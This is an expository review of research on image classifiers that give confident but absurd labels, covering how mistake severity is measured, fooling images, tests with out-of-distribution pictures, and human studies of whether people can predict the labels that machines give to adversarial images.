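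Gentler settings did better on iNaturalist'19, a collection of pictures of organisms in 1,010 classes. Soft labels with $\beta = 30$ slightly improved the average height per mistake, from 2.43 to 2.35, and left the error rate at 44.0%.

Bertinetto and colleagues also shuffled the iNaturalist tree, so that closeness in the tree no longer reflected biology, and trained classifiers on it. The classifiers were much worse at keeping their mistakes close to the correct label on the shuffled tree than on the real one. Related organisms tend to look alike, and a network whose only input is pixels can more easily learn a hierarchy that follows appearance. If a designer bases the distances on danger or cost instead, the network may have trouble respecting them.

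### Do people notice the difference?

Olmo and colleagues went further and asked people to judge the mistakes of classifiers trained on each of their distances. Their training method uses a table of weights $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is high if class $j$ is a reasonable label for class $i$. For a picture of class $i$, the training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\sum_j W_{ij} \log p_j,$$

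where $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$. Suppose that for a dog the weight is 0.4 for cat and 0.05 for airplane. If the classifier gives 0.6 to cat and 0.1 to airplane, these two classes add about 0.32 to the loss. With the probabilities swapped, they add about 0.95. Training therefore pushes the classifier's errors towards the nearer class.

This training also lowers the classifier's confidence, because the loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. If dog itself has a weight of 1 and these are the only three classes, the ideal output for a perfectly clear image of a dog is 69% dog, 28% cat and 3% airplane. A confidence threshold that suited the original classifier would need to change.

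For the human test, the researchers picked 50 ImageNet pictures and 60 pictures from a set they call CIFAR-10+. All the classifiers being compared had given these pictures labels far from the correct one. Workers rated each wrong label on the same scale from 0 to 4.

| Test pictures | Source of the weights | Accuracy | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none (standard training) | 79.68% | 1.456 |
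| ImageNet | WordNet | 78.74% | 2.897 |
| CIFAR-10+ | none (standard training) | 48.80% | 0.741 |
| CIFAR-10+ | CIFAR-10H | 43.23% | 1.799 |
| CIFAR-10+ | workers' class ratings | 47.50% | 1.725 |
| CIFAR-10+ | WordNet | 44.90% | 1.743 |

On ImageNet, the rating doubled while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10+, all three sources of weights brought the rating to roughly the same level, still below the middle of the scale, but the workers' class ratings reduced accuracy far less than the other two. The same pattern held on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, where accuracy fell from 91.85% to 91.17% with the class ratings, 86.03% with WordNet and 83.61% with CIFAR-10H. For a task with few classes, having 50 people spend ten minutes each rating the classes seems to be the best option.

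These ratings come from a small selection of especially bad mistakes, and the paper gives averages without margins of error. The gain on ordinary mistakes is probably much smaller. On CIFAR-100, when a standard network and a version fine-tuned with WordNet weights both misclassified a picture, they gave the same wrong label 69% of the time. The WordNet version's label was closer to the correct one in 18% of cases and the standard network's in 13%, but closeness was also measured with WordNet.

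The CIFAR-10+ pictures, which Olmo and colleagues call out-of-distribution, still show the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they are cases of covariate shift. As a result, nobody in the experiment rated a label given to an object outside those classes.

### Reviewing mistakes one at a time

Before anyone rates how bad a mistake is, someone has to check that it is a mistake. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if the picture shows several things, and some of the labels are wrong. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 validation pictures, with five people judging each proposed label. The original labels agreed with the new ones on 90.02% of the pictures that received a new label, and the predictions of two of the best classifiers of the time agreed slightly more often.

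Raters then looked at the remaining "mistakes" of various classifiers, together with the supposedly correct labels and sample pictures of those classes. They could call a prediction a clear mistake, call it correct, or say that they couldn't tell. More accurate classifiers made fewer clear mistakes. However, raters accepted a substantial share of the predictions that were wrong according to ImageNet's labels, and a smaller share of those that were wrong according to the new labels. They often couldn't decide between closely related classes. The study tests whether a label is wrong, but doesn't measure how wrong it is.

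Vasudevan and colleagues also judged how severe the mistakes were. The five of them reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a very large network, made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. They looked up class definitions, compared other pictures of the same class and discussed every new prediction on which they disagreed. In quite a few cases, one reviewer changed the outcome by pointing out something the others had missed. They concluded that 298 of the 676 predictions were correct, unclear or counted as mistakes because of a bad original label.

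Of the 378 real mistakes, the panel rated 40.7% as major and the rest as minor. Greedy Soups, a somewhat more accurate classifier, made 249 mistakes, of which 35.7% were major. The difference between the two percentages is too small to rule out chance.

The panel built a test called ImageNet-M from 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong classifiers had made major mistakes. The best classifier they tried got 42 right. The score still counts only right and wrong answers, and Vasudevan and colleagues point out that a future classifier might make only minor mistakes on the same pictures. The severity of a mistake depends on both the picture and the label, so someone has to judge each new wrong label.

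Expert review is the most careful of these methods and the only one in which people study both the individual picture and the exact class definition before judging how bad a mistake is. It is also slow, and another panel might separate major from minor mistakes differently.

### Removing the errors that have an explanation

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced the panel with a program and ran it on 962 classifiers. The program takes each error and tries a series of explanations, from the least to the most severe:

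1. The classes overlap. "Tusker", an animal with tusks, is a correct label for an African elephant.
2. The picture shows several listed things. A picture labelled "ox" may also contain a barn and a fence.
3. The classifier confused two similar classes, such as a French horn and a cornet. The researchers grouped most ImageNet classes by hand into 161 families that an untrained person could reasonably mix up.
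4. The picture contains an unlisted object, and the classifier gave it a closely related label.
5. The object is an unusual example of its class. The program takes this information from the review by Vasudevan and colleagues.
6. The label names something that often appears alongside the object but is missing here, as when a person in a ski mask leads to the label "ski".

The first two explanations clear the classifier of any mistake. Whatever remains after the sixth is a severe failure.

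The fourth explanation most closely matches the case of a wolf shown to a cat-dog classifier. In one example, a picture officially labelled "coral reef" shows two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species missing from ImageNet's list. The classifier predicted "rock beauty", another reef fish. To recognise such cases, the program first finds the ten most similar training pictures with CLIP, a model that compares pictures with each other and with text. If at least one of them belongs to the same family as the predicted label, the program treats the picture as containing something of that kind. It then collects candidate names from the family and from nearby parts of WordNet, and uses CLIP to select the name that fits the picture best. If that name is not an ImageNet class, the program classifies the error as a near label for an unlisted object.

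For two classifiers, the results can be compared with those of the expert panel.

| Classifier | Real mistakes | Near label for an unlisted object, according to the panel | According to the program | According to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 378 | 54 (14.3%) | 49 (13.0%) | 20 |
| Greedy Soups | 249 | 26 (10.4%) | 28 (11.2%) | 8 |

The shares are close, but the program and the panel mostly chose different pictures. For ViT-3B, the program found only 20 of the panel's 54 cases and called 14 of the other 34 severe failures. Over all categories, Peychev and colleagues report 73% agreement on the ViT-3B mistakes that the program could explain, but most of this agreement comes from ordinary confusions between similar classes. The program's figures for this category therefore give a rough total but are unreliable for any single picture.

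One rejected label shows how the program can be too strict. A classifier labeled a street scene with an airship and a clock "jinrikisha", a kind of rickshaw, apparently because of the carriages in the street. The program rejected the label because none of the ten similar training pictures showed an open cart, though many people would find "rickshaw" a reasonable label for a carriage.

The 14.3% is a share of mistakes, not the rate at which classifiers give reasonable answers to unlisted objects. The category includes only near labels by definition, so an unlisted object with an absurd label is counted elsewhere, under severe failures or misleading surroundings. Measuring the rate would require collecting pictures of unlisted objects and counting how many received near labels. The pictures here came from ImageNet's validation set, where nearly every picture also contains a listed class.

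An error can be explained and still be unreasonable. Peychev and colleagues mention that classifiers may answer "ox" for an empty green pasture, because oxen often stand on grass. A confident "ox" is preposterous there, even though its cause is obvious. This helps explain why the panel rated 40.7% of ViT-3B's mistakes as major while the program left only 16.4% unexplained.

The choice of measure also affects whether better classifiers appear to make more sensible mistakes. Peychev and colleagues found that the share of severe failures falls as accuracy rises, and falls especially fast among the most accurate classifiers. Bertinetto and colleagues had found almost no change in severity over the years, but they studied older classifiers and counted every answer that differed from the original ImageNet label as a mistake, including the many that later reviewers accepted. The newer result comes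 from far more classifiers and cleaner labels, but it concerns errors without an explanation, which are not quite the same as absurd ones.

### Judging from the names alone

*ImageNet-Hard* uses a much quicker method, which is to give a language model, GPT-3.5, the correct and predicted labels for each error and ask whether the confusion is plausible. The study tested classifiers on 10,980 pictures that a CLIP classifier got wrong even after 324 attempts at cropping and resizing them. The best classifier in the study, EfficientNet-L2, was right on 39% of them. GPT-3.5 rated 39.4% of EfficientNet-L2's errors "common", such as "barrel" for a bucket, and 60.6% "rare", such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a cloak.

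The 60.6% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose the hardest pictures on purpose. GPT-3.5 also never saw the pictures. If one shows a cloak next to a jigsaw puzzle, both labels are correct, but the names still look unrelated. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of the pictures have faulty labels. If EfficientNet-L2 got all of those "wrong", they would make up nearly a quarter of its errors, and some of the "rare" confusions would be due to the dataset.

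A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, could compare the predicted label with the picture itself. The program by Peychev and colleagues already uses one such model, CLIP, this way in one of its steps. People would still need to check a sample of the model's ratings, since it might make the same mistakes as the classifier.

### Adapting the measures to unlisted objects

These methods rate labels without using the classifier's confidence, so anyone counting preposterous answers has to record that separately. Vasudevan and colleagues' review tool did show the panel the classifier's top softmax score.

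The distances themselves are fairly easy to extend to out-of-distribution inputs. WordNet has an entry for aeroplanes whether or not a classifier has a class for them, so the distance between "aeroplane" and "dog" can be computed once someone names what is in the picture. Raters can judge the label directly against the picture without naming what it shows, which also lets them take appearance into account.

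A measure of unreasonableness should account for which classes the classifier can choose from. Suppose one classifier has only the classes "cat" and "dog", another also has "truck", and both label an aeroplane "dog". In the small tree, with "truck" added at the bottom of the vehicle branch, "dog" is at distance 1 from the aeroplane and "truck" is at 0.67. A user would find both answers equally absurd, but only the second classifier had a closer label available.

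## How often do classifiers give confident, absurd answers?

Most tests of classifiers on objects outside their classes record how confident the answers were, but not how far the labels were from what the pictures show. The share of confident answers is therefore an upper bound on the share of preposterous ones. If 60% of answers pass the confidence threshold and a third of those are reasonable mistakes, such as "dog" for a wolf, the preposterous rate is 40%. The two shares are equal when the pictures have nothing to do with any class, as when a classifier trained only on digits is given photographs of shoes.

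The measured rate depends on the choice of pictures as much as on the threshold. Someone who searches for pictures that produce confident mistakes can get a rate close to 100%. This proves that such mistakes exist, but not that they are common among pictures that weren't chosen to produce them.

### Pictures evolved to raise a network's confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a search modelled on evolution to find pictures that a network labels with high confidence but in which people would not recognise the object. They tested a digit classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a version of AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. The digit classifier had an error rate of 0.94%, and the AlexNet version had an error rate of 42.6%.

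The search keeps an archive with one picture per class, namely the picture that has so far received the highest probability for that class. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a picture from the archive at random.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the changed picture through the network.
4. Wherever the new picture has a higher probability for a class than the archived one, put it in that place.

Suppose the best starfish picture so far has a probability of 30% and the best baseball picture 5%. A new picture with 35% for starfish and 8% for baseball replaces both. The procedure selects pictures by these probabilities, whether or not they look like a starfish to a person.

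Nguyen and colleagues changed the pictures in two ways. The direct method starts from random noise and alters individual pixel values. The indirect method alters a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so one change can affect the whole picture and often produces symmetry or repetition. People had already used the indirect method on a website to breed pictures of recognisable things, so it could in principle have produced a recognisable starfish.

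| Network | What the search altered | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digit classifier | patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit classifier was very easy to fool. In fewer than 50 generations, every run of the direct method found, for each digit, a picture that looked like static but was classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was much harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.59%, well below the 50% threshold that suits a thousand classes, although the search reached at least 99% for 45 classes. With patterned pictures, its median confidence was about as high as for natural photographs.

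The patterned pictures reached lower confidence for breeds of dog and cat than for most other classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs and cats, so the network may have learned these animals better. ImageNet also has many similar breeds, and a picture that raises the score of one spaniel tends to raise the scores of the others, which limits the confidence any one of them can reach. For example, if two breeds have equal logits, neither can get more than 50% confidence.

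These medians measure only confidence. Many of the patterned pictures contain something typical of the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Some pictures resemble their class once a viewer knows the label. "Baseball" is a less absurd answer for red stitching than for static, so a count of preposterous answers would have to exclude some of these pictures.

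Part of the effect is specific to the network used to evolve the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting values, and evolved pictures for each. On average, the network not used to evolve a picture gave it the same label 64.4% of the time, but both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1% of the pictures. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the label for only about a fifth of the pictures.

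Averaging the outputs of three ImageNet networks did not stop the search either. After 4,000 generations, it had found pictures with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

The researchers also tried adding the fooling pictures to the training data as an extra class. For AlexNet, a new search against the retrained network reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. For the digit classifier, new searches still reached 99.99% after each of 15 rounds of retraining. The researchers suspected that patterned pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the extra class, so it had at least partly learned to detect the style of these pictures.

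The search tries a huge number of pictures and keeps the best, so none of these figures measures how often a classifier gives confident, absurd answers on the pictures it would ordinarily receive.

### Noise and other unselected pictures

Unoptimised random noise is a fairer test. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a small digit classifier with a 1.69% error rate on real digits averaged 91% confidence on noise, compared with 86% on the real digits it misclassified.

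They also tested it on other unfamiliar pictures and ran similar tests on two classifiers of small colour photographs. In Gaussian noise, pixel values follow a bell curve, while in uniform noise all values in a range are equally likely.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gaussian noise | 91% |
| Digits | uniform noise | 83% |
| Digits | printed characters | 92% |
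| Digits | handwritten characters | 86% |
| Digits | everyday objects in black and white | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 56% |

An average does not reveal how many answers passed a threshold. Let $s$ be the share of noise pictures on which the digit classifier's confidence was at least 0.9. These pictures contribute at most 1 each to the average and the others less than 0.9, so

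$$0.91 \le s + 0.9\,(1-s),$$

which gives $s \ge 0.1$. At least a tenth of the noise pictures therefore passed the threshold. All of them may have done so, because the average would also be 91% if every picture had a confidence of 0.91.

The averages for real scenes are even less informative. With ten classes, the minimum confidence is 10%, so if the average is 72%, anywhere from none to about 78% of the answers could have reached 90%. For CIFAR-100, an average of 56% is 56 times the minimum, but it could reflect moderate confidence in most answers or extreme confidence in a few.

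These tests also don't measure how far the label is from what the picture shows. A printed capital I can look like a 1, and a photograph of a harbour may contain a ship, which is one of the CIFAR-10 classes. The everyday objects are a cleaner test for the digit classifier, because a frog or a truck rarely looks like a digit.

### A digit classifier on 10,000 pictures of clothing

For the blog post *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model*, Dupont (2018) trained a small digit classifier that got about 98% of test digits right, then gave it a photograph of a chicken, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to grey. The classifier answered "5" with 99.9% confidence, higher than its confidence for many real fives.

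The chicken result could have been a fluke, so Dupont also ran the classifier on 10,000 pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten categories.

| Confidence threshold | Clothing pictures above it |
|---|---|
| 75% | 88.9% |
| 95% | 74.3% |
| 99% | 63.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the share must be between 74.3% and 88.9%. Dupont did not measure the distance between labels and pictures, but the pictures show garments and the labels are digits, so nearly all the labels are far off. Only an occasional garment, such as a narrow pair of trousers, might be mistaken for a 1. So this classifier gave preposterous answers to roughly three quarters of the pictures or more.

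Dupont's result fits the averages from Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests. If every picture had the lowest confidence its band allows, the average would be

$$0.634 \times 0.99 + 0.109 \times 0.95 + 0.146 \times 0.75 + 0.111 \times 0.1 \approx 0.85.$$

The highest values the bands allow would give about 0.96. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 87% confidence on everyday objects, within this range, though the network and pictures were different.

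Nobody picked the clothing pictures for difficulty, so the rate describes the whole collection. But it comes from one small network trained only on digits. Dupont calls the example artificial, since few people would give pictures of clothes to a digit classifier. The rate could be very different for a network that has learned to recognize a thousand kinds of object, including clothes and chickens.

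### Real photographs chosen because they fooled a network

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built a test called ImageNet-O from unaltered photographs of things that are missing from ImageNet-1K. They started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection gathered in the same way, and removed everything that belongs to ImageNet-1K. From the rest, they kept the pictures that a ResNet-50 labeled with high confidence (they give no threshold), then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand.

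This ResNet-50 gives confident answers on nearly all of ImageNet-O because the images were selected for that, so these results can't be used to estimate how often it is confident about unlisted objects in general. That estimate would require knowing how many pictures the filter examined and how many it kept.

A companion test, ImageNet-A, shows how strict such a selection can be. It contains difficult photographs of objects on the classifier's list, so those pictures do have a correct label. The researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Only 8,925, or 11%, passed a filter that discarded a picture if the networks recognised the dragonfly in any of several crops or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. The researchers then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and chose 80 by hand. They write that they could have chosen hundreds more,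 but a failure rate on pictures selected this way doesn't apply to dragonfly photographs in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-O pictures that fooled one network also fool others. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR. A detector flags pictures as out-of-distribution (OOD), starting with those the network classifies least confidently. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are OOD, and recall is the share of all OOD pictures flagged so far. The AUPR is roughly the average precision as recall rises from zero to 100%.

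Suppose a test has two OOD pictures and ten in-distribution (ID) pictures, and a detector ranks the OOD ones first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first OOD picture and 2/4 at the second, which averages to 75%. In a large test with a random ranking, precision stays close to the share of OOD pictures. For ImageNet-O, the chance level is 16.67%, which corresponds to 2,000 OOD pictures among 12,000.

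| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| Chance | 16.67% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

The ResNet-50's score is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the pictures to fool that kind of network. DenseNet-121 played no part in the selection and did no better than chance, so the pictures exploit weaknesses that the networks share. DeiT-base, a vision transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, scored highest of the networks tested, but on average only about one in four of the pictures it flagged was really OOD.

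Like AUROC, AUPR depends only on the order of the confidence values. The other networks' low scores therefore mean that confidence did not separate the two groups well, but they do not measure how high that confidence was.

The score also doesn't depend on which label an unlisted object received. One of the unlisted objects is a Tyrannosaurus rex, which looks much like the triceratops on ImageNet's list. Labeling it "triceratops" would be reasonable, but it would affect the AUPR exactly as much as labeling it "toaster" with the same confidence.

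For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues accounted for the severity of mistakes by choosing 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and avoiding groups that are easy to confuse. They wanted mistakes to be more like calling a Persian cat a candle than like mistaking one terrier for another. This is an easy way to account for severity without rating every answer, but it only partly worked, because one of the most common confusions was between Persian cats and lynxes, which are fairly similar. Other mistakes were as absurd as intended, such as labels that switched between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" across photographs of a swimming alligator.

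The newest of these networks, DeiT, dates from about 2021, so their scores cannot be taken as rates for current vision transformers, CLIP-type classifiers (which match a picture to class names written as text), or multimodal models that have to choose from a closed list.

### X-ray classifiers on shoulders, cats and dogs

Classifiers trained on little data are a more practical case. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, often with a few hundred pictures. In *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis* (2020), Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues studied how such classifiers respond to pictures that are not chest X-rays.

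Their training set had 275 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 76 of people without it. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to output the probability of COVID-19. They compared this standard version with several alternatives, including a Bayesian network, which averages over many plausible settings of the weights, and an ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks. All the models were about 80% accurate on validation X-rays from the same source. But 78% of the training X-rays showed COVID-19, so if the validation X-rays had the same mix, a program that always answered "COVID-19" would have done nearly as well.

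Mallick and colleagues then gave the models X-rays of shoulders and hands. In one example, both the standard and Bayesian networks confidently labelled a shoulder as COVID-19. The paper plots the number of confident answers against the confidence threshold but does not state the counts in the text. The paper's proposed method, probabilistic neighbourhood component analysis (PNCA), gave far fewer confident answers than the others.

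PNCA builds on a simpler method that compares the features of a new picture with those of every training picture. If $z$ stands for the new picture's features and $z_j$ for those of training picture $j$, that picture receives the share

$$q_j = \frac{e^{-\|z-z_j\|^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|z-z_i\|^2}},$$

and the probability of COVID-19 is the sum of the shares of all COVID-19 pictures. This is softmax again, with distances in place of logits, and it has the same weakness. Take one training picture of each kind, at squared distances of 1 and 4 from the new one. The nearer picture receives 95%. At squared distances of 101 and 104, it still receives 95%, although the new picture is now far from both.

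PNCA uses several versions of the network, each with different weights, and averages their similarities before computing the shares. If some versions place a shoulder nearer to the COVID-19 pictures and others nearer to the rest, the averages can be close, which lowers the confidence. The confidence can remain high if all the versions agree.

An earlier version of the study is better known because it used pictures of cats and dogs. *Cats Cured of Covid*, a news item from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the standard network labelled about 2,500 of 25,000 cat and dog pictures (10%) as COVID-19, while PNCA mislabelled 1,000 (4%). The item describes the PNCA errors as highly confident but gives no confidence threshold.

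These figures need caution because the version of the study with the cats was retracted, and the 10% is a second-hand figure from that version. Improbable Research's *Dead Salmon Spirit* (2020) had presented the study under its original title, "Can Your AI Differentiate Cats from Covid-19?". The next day, Improbable Research published a note from one of the researchers, who objected that the study was not about cat images, said that it had not been presented at the workshop named on its first page, and reported its retraction. The published note does not include a reason for the retraction. The version of July 2020 has a new title, and its main experiments use shoulders and hands.

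Even if the 10% figure is accurate, the share of preposterous answers from this classifier could be higher. The figure counts only the cats and dogs labelled "COVID-19", and the classifier had one other possible answer. If that answer means "a chest X-ray without COVID-19", it is just as preposterous for a photograph of a cat, and every confident case should count too. If the screen shows only "no COVID-19", the answer is true of most cats, and few users would notice that anything had gone wrong.

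## Can people predict the labels that machines give to strange images?

A label can seem absurd because nothing in the picture supports it, or because the viewer has missed the detail that does. Some fooling pictures, such as the red stitching that AlexNet labelled "baseball", make sense once the viewer knows the label. If people can usually work out why a classifier answered as it did, "preposterous" may be too harsh a word. Two teams of psychologists tested whether people can do this and reached opposite conclusions, partly from the same data.

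### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its answers. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 of the patterned pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Each picture came with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 pictures. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%, and they tended to prefer it on 45 of the 48 pictures.

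The machine's label is easy to pick out when the alternative is random. Zhou and Firestone point out that someone might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob merely because bagels are golden. They therefore ran a version in which the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Another version showed all 48 labels at once. In a variant of that version, people used the same 48 labels to answer the question "What is this?", without having to think about a machine.

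The other four experiments used coloured static, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill". Apart from the static, these pictures show familiar things that have a correct label, so they test errors provoked on known classes.

Zhou and Firestone gave the average agreement only for their first experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated it for all eight from the original data. The last column of the table corrects these averages for guessing. If people know the answer on a share $k$ of the trials and guess on the rest, with a chance $g$ of being right, their agreement is $a = k + g(1-k)$, so

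$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling pictures | AlexNet's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterned fooling pictures | AlexNet's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterned fooling pictures | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterned fooling pictures | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
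| Static | eight pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits | nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

The correction is crude, because people often have a hunch, which is somewhere between knowing and guessing blindly. But the first four rows use the same 48 pictures. If people had recognised the object in half of them, adding 46 labels would have made little difference. The drop from 48% to 8% suggests that people succeeded with two labels mostly by ruling out the random one.

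### How 88% and 10% can describe the same answers

Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of people in the experiment with 48 labels agreed with the machine at above-chance rates, which sounds far more impressive than 10%. Someone who guesses on every picture will match AlexNet on one picture out of 48 on average, so they counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one.

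Dujmović and colleagues calculated how people guessing at random would score under this rule. About 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so the rule would give 45% agreement. The 88% is therefore good evidence that real participants did better than chance, which Dujmović and colleagues accept, but a poor measure of how much better. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels in the two versions matched AlexNet on as many as half of the pictures.

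The averages also hide large differences between pictures. One picture labelled "chainlink fence" simply looks like a chain-link fence, so its label is right and nobody should count it as a mistake. Another, labelled "computer keyboard", has rows of rectangles that would suit a keyboard and several other things. On 21 of the 48 pictures, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance. (Zhou and Firestone had put 79% of the pictures above chance. The difference probably comes from how each team treated pictures just over the line.)

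The "What is this?" version is the closest test of whether people would have given the same label themselves. AlexNet's label was their most common choice for only 10 of the 48 pictures. Zhou and Firestone report a more generous count from the version where people guessed the machine's answer. In that version, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the pictures, against 10% by chance. Both counts are consistent with AlexNet's label often being one of several that people find vaguely suitable, but seldom the one they would pick.

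### Rival labels that share a colour or a shape

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. The most informative one used ten of the same pictures, each with four labels. One group of 100 people saw the machine's label alongside three random alternatives. For another 100, the researchers chose alternatives that shared a visible feature with the picture. For example, AlexNet labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

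People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were similar-looking, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had given these labels more than 99% confidence with all thousand ImageNet classes available, including the alternatives.

The researchers picked the rival labels by eye, so another choice might have produced a somewhat different figure. Still, a photograph of an actual volcano would surely pass this test, since hardly anyone would label it "table lamp". People can use the orange curve to rule out "pinwheel", but it isn't enough for them to settle on "volcano".

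Agreement also depended heavily on which fooling picture represented a class. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five pictures for each class, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like it. Other people then matched these pictures to labels, choosing between the network's label and random alternatives. They did well on the best pictures but chose the network's label less often than chance for the worst. The network was equally confident about both groups.

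A further experiment added the pictures that fool digit classifiers. With ten labels to choose from, people matched the ImageNet network's label 26% of the time. On the digit pictures, their matches were slightly above the 10% chance level for the patterns and exactly at chance for the static. Digit classifiers label these pictures with almost complete confidence, so a classifier can be highly confident even when people can detect nothing in the picture that supports its label.

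People had done better with static that fools ImageNet networks in Zhou and Firestone's study, matching pictures to the machine's labels 29% of the time, when chance was 12.5%. Zhou and Firestone noticed that such pictures often contain a small object near the middle, visible on a close look. Dujmović and colleagues made new static by a different method, starting from random pixels and repeatedly adjusting them until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 99%. People asked to find, say, the robin among three of these pictures performed at chance, and they did not do reliably better on any single picture.

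A picture that fools a single network may only reflect a quirk of that network, so the last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues used pictures that fool many. They searched 10,000 evolved pictures and kept 20 to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. People again did better than chance when the alternative labels were random, and worse than chance when the alternatives resembled the picture. With alternatives that resembled the picture, two networks agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

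That last figure comes from a deliberately hard test. The researchers based the rival labels on names that other people had suggested for the pictures, and they had removed pictures that looked like their class. Even so, the result undermines the idea that people will find a label convincing if many networks give it to the same picture.

Zhou and Firestone had conjectured something similar, that if the noise in a picture is visible and fools many accurate networks, people will tend to judge that the picture resembles the class the networks choose. The results are compatible with this if "resembles" means looking more like that class than like something random, but they count against it if the class has to be what people would actually see.

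### A predictable answer can still be preposterous

Neither team let people answer "none of these". A person who found both "bagel" and "pinwheel" ridiculous still had to choose one, and counted as agreeing with the machine if they chose its label, "bagel". Such a test can show which label fits better, but not whether either fits well enough to be reasonable.

Naming the pictures without any list would be harder. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily come up with the machine's labels without some idea of the options. This would not be a general weakness in naming things, since Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, found that people did about as well on photographs of everyday objects when they named them freely as when they had a list of categories.

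Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is one. Ordinary classifiers don't have separate labels for these two cases, and the people in these experiments didn't either.

People can predict some preposterous answers and fail to predict some reasonable ones. A confident answer of "ox" for an empty pasture is easy to predict but still preposterous. When a dog-breed classifier labels a wolf "malamute", the answer is reasonable if labels close to the correct one are accepted, but few people could have predicted the specific breed.

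This is a problem for definitions that rest on surprise, such as Olmo and colleagues' definition of "egregious" mistakes. Surprise wears off with practice, and people in Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static improved noticeably over just eight trials. Hints also helped in *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026), a study of the animals that people see in clouds. People's answers matched a model's predictions more than twice as well after they had watched a video that enhanced the intended animal. People led to expect faces or letters even report them in about a third of pure-noise pictures, according to the review of earlier work in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026).

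If answers counted as preposterous only when they surprised raters, the rate of preposterous answers would fall as raters gained experience, even if the classifier stayed the same. A safer method is to ask raters what they see before they learn the label, and then ask whether the label is an acceptable description, allowing "no" as an answer. Whether they can see *why* the classifier gave that label is a separate question. Under the working definition, a confident "bagel" for a golden blob is still preposterous if raters see only a blob, even if they could easily have predicted the label.

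### Does the label depend on what people see?

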